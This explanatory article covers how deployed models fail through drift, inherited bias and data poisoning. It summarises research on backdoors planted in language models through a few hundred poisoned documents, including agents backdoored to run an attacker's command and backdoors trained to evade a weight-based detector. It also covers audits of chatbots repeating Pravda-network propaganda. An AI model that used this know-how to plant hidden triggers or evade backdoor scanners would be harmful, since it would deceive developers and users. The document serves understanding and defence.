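# How deployed AI systems fail through poisoned data, drift and inherited bias

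## How a model that passed its tests can fail in use

A predictive model is a rule that a computer works out from past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients are about to become seriously ill. Developers test models before anyone relies on them, but some that pass still do harm. Somebody may have tampered with the data behind the model, or the world may have changed since developers collected the data. The data may also reflect past unfairness, which the model then repeats when it scores new cases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn from data collected in advance and are subject to the same problems.

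The mechanics are easier to follow with a single example, so take an invented lender, Larkfield, which makes small personal loans.

### From past loans to a live score

Larkfield has records of 100,000 past loans. Each record contains the inputs, X, which are what Larkfield knew on the day of the application: income, existing debts, years in the current job, and whether the applicant had missed a phone bill in the past year. It also contains the outcome, Y, which is either default (falling 90 days behind within two years) or repayment. One loan in ten defaulted.

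The developers set aside 20,000 loans and train on the other 80,000. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a formula until the formula's estimates match the recorded outcomes as closely as it can get them. The finished formula takes an applicant's X and estimates P(Y given X), the chance that someone with those inputs defaults. The developers then run it on the other 20,000 loans to check whether it has merely memorised its training cases.

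If the results are good enough, Larkfield deploys the model. The model scores new applicants, and the lender approves or declines them based on their scores. A year later, the developers add newer loans to the records and retrain the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a model's life cycle into a training stage and a deployment stage, with testing usually before deployment. Retraining links the two stages because the loans Larkfield makes using one model become training data for the next.

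### Ten loans from the test

Suppose ten of the held-out loans look like this. Larkfield made all ten, so it knows how each one ended. It doesn't know how loans to the people it turned away would have ended, a gap that statisticians call selective labels.

| Loan | Estimated chance of default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | Repaid |
| B | 8% | Repaid |
| C | 12% | Repaid |
| D | 15% | Repaid |
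| E | 20% | Defaulted |
| F | 25% | Repaid |
| G | 35% | Repaid |
| H | 50% | Defaulted |
| I | 60% | Repaid |
| J | 70% | Defaulted |

Larkfield plans to decline anyone at 40% or above, which would have ruled out H, I and J. Credit modellers call default the "positive" case because it is the event they want to predict. Borrower I is therefore a false positive, because Larkfield would have declined someone who repaid. Borrower E is a false negative, because Larkfield would have approved someone who defaulted. Seven borrowers repaid and three did not, so the false positive rate is one in seven and the false negative rate is one in three. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 20%, Larkfield would decline E, but also F and G, who both repaid.

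A model is well calibrated if its predicted percentages match the actual rates, so that about 20% of all applicants with a 20% score default. Ten loans are far too few to check this for each score band, but the total matches, since the ten estimates add up to 3.0 expected defaults and three borrowers defaulted.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The table has 21 pairs (three defaulters times seven repayers). J scores above all seven repayers, H above six and E above four, so the defaulter scores higher in 17 of the 21 pairs and the AUC is 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1.

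Halving every score in the table leaves the order unchanged, so AUC is still 0.81. But the estimates then add up to only 1.5 defaults, and because the highest score is now 35%, Larkfield approves all ten applicants. A lender that tracked only AUC would have no warning of this.

### When borrowers or the economy change

Drift is a change, after deployment, in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the outcome. The usual way to sort its forms starts from the joint probability of inputs and outcome, which splits in two ways:

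P(X, Y) = P(Y given X) × P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y)

P(X) describes how common each kind of applicant is, and P(Y) is the base rate, the overall share of loans that default.

Suppose Larkfield signs a deal with a phone app, and most of its new applicants are in their first job. At any given income, debt and job history, they default as often as earlier applicants did. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y given X) does not. The overall default rate may well rise because the new mix of applicants is riskier. The formula can still be right for each applicant, though its estimates will be rougher for kinds of people who were rare in the training data.

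Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X). For example, when the largest employer in Larkfield's home town announces that it will close, ten years in the same job stops being a good sign in applications from its staff, even though their forms look just as they did a year ago. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict how students will perform, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y given X) is what these models estimate.

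The third case is a change in the base rate, which researchers call label shift or prior probability shift. Suppose a recession doubles Larkfield's default rate from 10% to 20%, while defaulters and repayers, as groups, look the way they always did. P(Y) has changed but P(X given Y) has not, and the old formula no longer holds. For example, say 60% of defaulters had missed a phone bill, against 20% of repayers. Before the recession, 1,000 applicants include 100 future defaulters, 60 of them with a missed bill, and 900 repayers, 180 of them with one. An applicant with a missed bill therefore has a 60 in 240 chance of default, or 25%. In the recession, the same calculation gives 120 in 280, or 43%. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that even if P(X given Y) is constant, a change in the base rate can change P(Y given X).

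The odds of default rise by the same factor for every applicant, 2.25 in this example, so their ranking doesn't change. AUC therefore stays the same, but the predicted probabilities are no longer calibrated.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three kinds of model on loans that the US online lender LendingClub had issued in 2013, then scored 293,057 of its loans from 2016. The models' ranking of loans by risk was weak but did not get worse, with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and between 0.62 and 0.66 on the 2016 loans. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' estimated chances of default for the 2016 loans were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting all the scores by a single constant, chosen to match the new default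 rate, removed between 64% and 93% of that error.

That correction used the 2016 outcomes, which no lender could have had in 2016. It is also unclear what kind of change affected the models. The dataset omits loans that were still unresolved, which may skew the later years towards loans that ended early. If so, some of the rise in defaults comes from how the compilers built the dataset and not from borrowers. Shoeibi and colleagues could not separate the two effects, and their method could detect only large changes in P(Y given X), so it may have missed a subtler concept drift.

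The term "concept drift" has no settled meaning. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, applies it to any change in P(X, Y), including covariate shift. The narrower meaning is more useful to a lender because different changes need different repairs. A new constant may be enough after a change in the base rate, whereas a changed link between inputs and outcome calls for retraining on new cases. Real shifts also tend to occur together. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that when both P(X) and P(Y given X) change, a remedy designed for only one is not enough.

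### Faults that come in with the data

Drift starts after launch. Several other faults are already in the records when training begins.

The simplest cause of such a failure is an unrepresentative sample. If Larkfield trained its model on 100,000 loans made in branches and then uses it on a website, the applicants differ from the training cases from the first day, without any drift.

Historical bias is harder to spot, because the records can be accurate. Suppose Larkfield's loan officers used to charge people from one district two percentage points more interest than others with the same finances. The extra interest made their loans harder to repay, so more of them defaulted. A model trained on those loans learns to associate the district with default and assigns a higher risk to everyone who lives there, including people the officers never overcharged.

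The developers introduce a proxy label when they choose Y. Larkfield wants to know who can afford a loan, but its records show who fell 90 days behind, so it trains on that. Falling behind doesn't match being unable to afford the loan when, for example, a borrower with plenty of money withholds payments in a dispute, or a struggling one keeps up only because a relative pays. Shoeibi and colleagues likewise treat default in general as an operational stand-in for credit risk.

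Data can also become corrupted by accident. For example, a software update might write monthly income into the field for annual income. This can corrupt the training data as the lender assembles it, or just as easily corrupt live applications after launch.

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training records to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by what they achieve. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance until the model is useless. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen cases, which at Larkfield might be the applications of one fraud ring. A backdoor takes effect only when a particular trigger appears in the input, so the attacker must influence both the training data and what the deployed model later receives.

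Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy, but Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". They recommend controlling who can access the training data, keeping a verifiable history of where each record came from, and screening out odd records before training. In their account of backdoors, screening works best when the attacker has planted a lot of data, and a few well-disguised records are more likely to get through.

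The NIST taxonomy deals only with adversaries, so a coding slip or a recession falls outside it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) took a wider view in *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which it wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers the data supply chain (data and models obtained from other parties), maliciously modified data, and drift, and places them along a six-stage life cycle from planning to monitoring. Supply-chain risks apply at every stage, malicious changes from data collection onward, and drift once the model is in use.

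Poisoned data, drift and inherited bias are worth treating together because an operator whose model has started to go wrong does not know at first which of them is the cause. The speed of the change is an unreliable guide, although the NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb that gradual change more likely means drift and abrupt change more likely means an attack. The first cause of drift on their list is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change (and arguably corruption, since nothing in the world has changed). A targeted attack that alters thirty decisions a year would produce no visible jump.

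Retraining adds another fault, the feedback loop, in which a model's decisions shape the data its developers later use to train or judge it. Larkfield sets interest rates by risk score. People in the overcharged district get high scores, so they pay higher rates and default more often as a result. Those defaults enter the next year's training data and appear to confirm the model's scores.

### Why these failures are silent

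None of this stops the software from running. According to *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter on the reliability of machine learning, ordinary programs often crash or display an error when they fail, while machine-learning systems keep running and return wrong answers. Larkfield's model will turn any properly formatted application into a percentage, even if the income on it is wrong.

The held-out test gives less protection than it seems to, because the developers drew the test loans at random from the same records as the training loans. If one training loan in twenty has monthly income in the annual field, so does about one test loan in twenty. Borrowers from the overcharged district did default more often in both sets, so a model that predicts this scores better on the test. If an attacker has slipped 50 false loans into the 100,000, about ten of them land in the test set, where a model scores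 better if it has learned what the attacker wanted. Even if the test outcomes are all genuine, ten wrong answers in 20,000 lower accuracy by only 0.05 of a percentage point. A backdoor does not lower the model's accuracy at all in a test where no loan contains the trigger.

One remedy is to test on later loans instead of random ones, which modellers call out-of-time testing. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example using 1.35 million real loans. The model trains on loans issued before 2010 and is then tested on each year's loans in turn, through 2018. US bank regulators mention out-of-time testing in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), along with continued monitoring and comparing a model's estimates with real outcomes. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI. A later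 test set shows how a model would have coped with past drift, but if the bias or the poor choice of Y runs through every year of the data, the later years contain it too.

Lenders also have to wait to learn whether a model's predictions were right. Larkfield cannot count a loan as repaid until two years have passed, so when a model goes live, its newest training loans with complete results are already two years old. Complete results for the model's own first month of lending arrive two years later. With annual retraining, a successor has by then been making the decisions for a year. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of reliable true outcomes and the difficulty of detecting drift at all among the barriers to monitoring. It mainly concerns generative AI, which,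 unlike lending, may never have a recorded right answer to compare with.

Larkfield can monitor its applicants in the meantime, for instance with the population stability index, which measures how far scores or inputs have moved from a reference period. The index would detect the newcomers from the phone app but not the effect of the factory closure, because the information on the forms has not changed. The first sign of trouble would be missed payments some months later.

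## The experiment in which 250 documents poisoned language models of every size tested

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, they use a huge collection of text, most of it copied from the public web, to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers in its formula) so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In fine-tuning, they use a much smaller set of chosen examples to train the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone might get text into the pretraining data.

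Until 2025, researchers who studied this risk usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as the 0.1% used in one earlier experiment. If so, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they train on more text and the same share would mean more documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues found that this assumption was wrong for the simple backdoors they tried (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich.

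### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount to separate the effect of model size from that of data size, so the smallest data set had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each data set. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

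The researchers chose a harmless backdoor, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose it partly because gibberish is easy to measure before any fine-tuning. They measured it with perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 30 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a pick from 30 equally likely options. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase of more than 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

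With 100 poisoned documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor. With 250, models of every size did, and perplexity rose by more than 200. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model trained with 250 poisoned documents ended with a rise of about 240, while the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the share of poisoned text were decisive, because poisoned text made up the largest share of the smallest model's training data. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended with rises between about 355 and 460.

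The runs with half and double the data support the same conclusion. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity began to rise after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the model had processed by then.

### What a fixed count changes

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. It was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion, a share about 22 times as large. The table compares the 250 documents with what an attacker would need if the share had to stay at 0.0035%. Its last row is hypothetical, since the study went no further than 260 billion tokens.

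| Training data | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 40 billion (2 billion parameters) | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 140 billion (7 billion parameters) | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 260 billion (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 15 trillion (hypothetical) | 0.0000028% | about 310,000 |

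Collecting more text doesn't protect a model when attackers need only a fixed number of documents, as it would if they needed a fixed share of the training data. It may even hurt, because a larger collection draws on more websites and so gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

One likely reason for the result is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so even in a large clean dataset, few directly contradict what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples.

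The researchers checked the finding with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The model needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor.

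Poisoning that aims to make a model worse at everything seems to work differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned and clean models on ordinary text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows a power law in the poisoned share, ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training length. Because the damage depends on the share of bad documents, a fixed number of them should matter less as the data set grows. Halder and colleagues also had to use larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

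This is bad news for Poison Fountain, a project that an anonymous group launched in January 2026 with the declared aim of damaging AI models. It asks website owners to feed corrupted text to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. Nobody has publicly shown that it has affected any model. By contrast, it is unclear whether the operators of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, meant to influence chatbots.

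### Poisoned fine-tuning and later clean training

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor. They also trained the language-switching backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

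Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia they weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that commercial models receive. A hundred such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. But the researchers could choose examples that opposed the backdoor because they knew what it did. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't choose examples this way.

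Earlier work had found backdoors harder to remove. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into models and found that they survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. Because the team added the backdoors in fine-tuning, their result doesn't show whether a backdoor learned from web text would also survive.

### Getting text in, and doing more harm with it

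The 250-document result has limits. The attack only made models print gibberish, which is a nuisance. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is modest next to the largest commercial models, and the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular document into a training set, rather than the number of documents needed.

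Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is. They studied text that outsiders can add to other people's web pages, such as reader comments. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data:

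0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They worked with archived copies instead of posting on real sites, so they may have overestimated how many sites would accept the comments. They also tested only one set of filters, and a commercial developer's could be stricter.

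The researchers then tested a subtler effect than gibberish. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one of two rival companies, without using a trigger. Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted the models' preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

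By contrast, larger models were more vulnerable in an experiment on agents, which are models that can take actions such as running commands on a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pretraining data so that an agent would run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. Each agent had 32 tries at every test prompt, and the attack counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

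The two studies' results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning examples can counteract a general slant but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. Neither study included a model anywhere near the size of the leading commercial ones.

Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for every behaviour. Their 0.1% share amounted to about half a million documents. When they reduced this to 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the success rate of the weaker trigger on the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single run. All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

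Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoored agents. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

Daniel Alber and colleagues studied poison that needs no trigger in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. They added AI-written medical misinformation to The Pile, a public collection of training text, and trained models on the result. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The false claims filled 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The team had generated 150,000 articles in a single day, so 2,000 were easy to produce.

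NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where members of the team work, reports that the most popular public benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones. These benchmarks cover all of medicine, so errors on one subject may barely change the total score.

The researchers had more success when they checked models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, for example between a drug and the disease it treats. Their software picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags any that have no matching link in the graph. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content almost in real time, though that figure doesn't count false alarms. The method also needs a subject whose accepted facts have already been compiled, so it would be little use against a backdoor that runs commands.

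### Checking the data before training

A developer can begin by keeping records of each document's origin, known as provenance records, as the NIST taxonomy recommends. The collector computes a short fingerprint of each file, and later users recompute it to check whether the file has changed. If the developer finds one poisoned document, the records also help find others from the same source.

Fingerprints catch changes made after collection, but not poison that was already in a page when the crawler copied it. Even pages from reputable sources can be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates. They haven't tested either idea.

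The next step is filtering. The filters in Graf and colleagues' test first applied rules on features such as length and repetition, then checked that the text was in English, and finally scored its quality. Together they removed 94.5% of the planted comments that had survived text extraction. But they also removed 92.8% of ordinary comments, so they caught most of the poison only because they tended to reject pages with comments. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. That removed gibberish and similar poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning.

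The fixed count also makes filtering harder, because a filter has to catch a larger share of the poison as the attacker plants more. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and needs 250, the filter has to catch more than 75% of them. If the attacker plants 100,000, it has to catch more than 99.75%. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a filter must find nearly all the poison. Their poisoned documents could read like ordinary technical writing, which gives a filter little to detect.

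Deduplication removes repeated copies of a document. It would stop an attacker who published the same page 250 times, but in Graf and colleagues' test it did not change how much poison survived, because the software compared whole documents and the planted comments were on pages that otherwise differed.

### Looking for a backdoor in a trained model

Developers can also look for signs of poisoning in how a trained model responds. Outlier analysis represents each input as a list of numbers from the model's internal state, then flags inputs whose numbers are far from those of normal inputs. Influence analysis, or attribution, estimates how much particular training examples contributed to an output. An output is suspicious if trusted examples cannot account for it.

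*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares the two approaches on language models with known backdoors. Two standard outlier detectors did little better than guessing, while the attribution method had an AUC of 0.987 to 0.992, which is close to perfect. The tests included a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine internal states, and that training made the standard detectors worse.

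A buyer who downloads a model may want to find the trigger before using the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft to do this. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples unusually well.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model often writes out pieces of its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and looks for fragments that keep recurring. It then puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger:

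- the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt;
- its output becomes much more predictable;
- its output differs sharply from what it writes without the fragment.

Finally, the scanner ranks the most suspicious fragments. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

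Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and recovered working triggers from most of the models backdoored to write insecure code. Thirteen models are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time.

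The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It also needs the model's files, so customers who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot use it. For them, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a cruder method, which feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt in the hope of revealing the trigger. Across six backdoored models, this method found a trigger in 2.2% of rounds, compared with 0.8% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. In one of the six models, neither method found a trigger.

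*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the model. It computes a statistic from the parameters that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. In two small models, the top-ranked candidate was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The researchers then acted as an attacker and trained 16 backdoors while avoiding the part of the model that the method examines. The method found none of them, and evading it did not make them less effective.

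That failure weakens Anthropic's argument that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". Anthropic reasons that attackers have to choose their poisoned text before defenders can inspect the data and the model. But an attacker who knows how defenders will inspect the model can prepare for it, at least if the attacker controls the training. Someone who only plants text on websites is much less able to do so.

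For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more promising to check actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue the attacker's command. An operator can restrict the agent to approved commands or have a person confirm risky ones, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues did not measure how well such checks would stop their attack.

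## The Pravda network and the dispute over whether it poisoned chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in bulk, all of it reposted from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram. VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), Nelly P. of the research company CheckFirst counts 15 million articles since June 2023, on 88 websites and in 47 languages. About 18,000 more appear every day.

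Hardly anyone seems to visit the sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English-language sites had 955 monthly visitors, compared with 14.4 million for the site of Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network's likely audience was AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) agree. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) cites as evidence that the English-language site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the whole site easy to copy. The evidence also includes a boast by John Mark Dougan, an American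 propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

None of this proves that the network's operators meant to poison chatbots. Ordinary publishers also give crawlers a directory and try to rank well in search results. NewsGuard dates the network's launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so its founders probably didn't build it for chatbots. Its purpose may have changed since. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes another use, keeping material from EU-sanctioned outlets in circulation. Dougan had reason to exaggerate, and NewsGuard does not name him as one of the network's operators.

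The evidence of intent is stronger for a different operation. According to the newsletter International Intrigue, Bloomberg obtained leaked documents in which a Kremlin-linked unit described making 200,000 German web pages to manipulate the sources that AI systems use. Similar documents about the Pravda network would settle the question of its intent.

### Why two audits of 2025 disagree

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It wrote three prompts for each claim. The first was a neutral question about the claim, and the second was a request for more detail that assumed the claim was true. The third was a request meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their answers,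 refuted it in 48% and gave no verdict in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). On 22 April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, running four separate sessions with each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
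|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Claims | 15, all spread by the network | 13, of which 5 came from NewsGuard, 3 were well known and widely debunked, and 5 were obscure |
| Wording | One neutral, one leading and one hostile prompt per claim | One yes-or-no question per claim |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had never banned Donald Trump's social network, but six of the chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and no chatbot linked to a Pravda site in reply.

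The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with nothing more than a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim, so their 5% leaves out some unsatisfactory answers, such as ten that cited a Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

The two teams' figures for answers that linked to the network, 12% and 8%, are much closer than their figures for answers that repeated a claim. This suggests that the teams differed less in how often they came across the network's pages than in what they asked and how they marked the answers. NewsGuard's 33% also doesn't measure the network's influence. Only 56 answers linked to one of its false stories, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots that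 never cite sources, but the network copies its claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot could also have found them on other sites.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links they found to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 links came in answers to five of the 13 questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about well-known claims produced none. Copilot supplied 28 of the links and Grok the other six. Gemini never linked to the network, but it gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim.

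The researchers reason that successful grooming would have produced links on all kinds of subjects. That doesn't follow, because flooding the web with copies would work first on subjects where there is little else to find. Riddle, a site that covers Russian affairs, argues along these lines that the study's findings do not contradict NewsGuard's. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they would expect it to concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies everything. But copying everything also fills the voids, whether or not anyone planned it.

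Data voids can also close. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal retest in November 2025 of two claims NewsGuard had tested. ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checks. The chatbots may have improved, or publicity about the audit may have led people to write about claims that few had refuted before.

### The audits of 2026

Audit results from 2026 vary just as widely, again depending on the questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test for which the US broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false claims from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The reporter, Huo Jingnan, writes that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

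In July, the British think tank Demos published a study of a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it as a fake human rights organisation, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. According to Euronews (2026), the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one in six of the 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

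Mistral, one of the developers, replied that it takes disinformation extremely seriously and keeps improving its detection. OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content, and that the company is working to detect covert influence campaigns. Flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but argues that this doesn't show anyone rigged the websites for AI.

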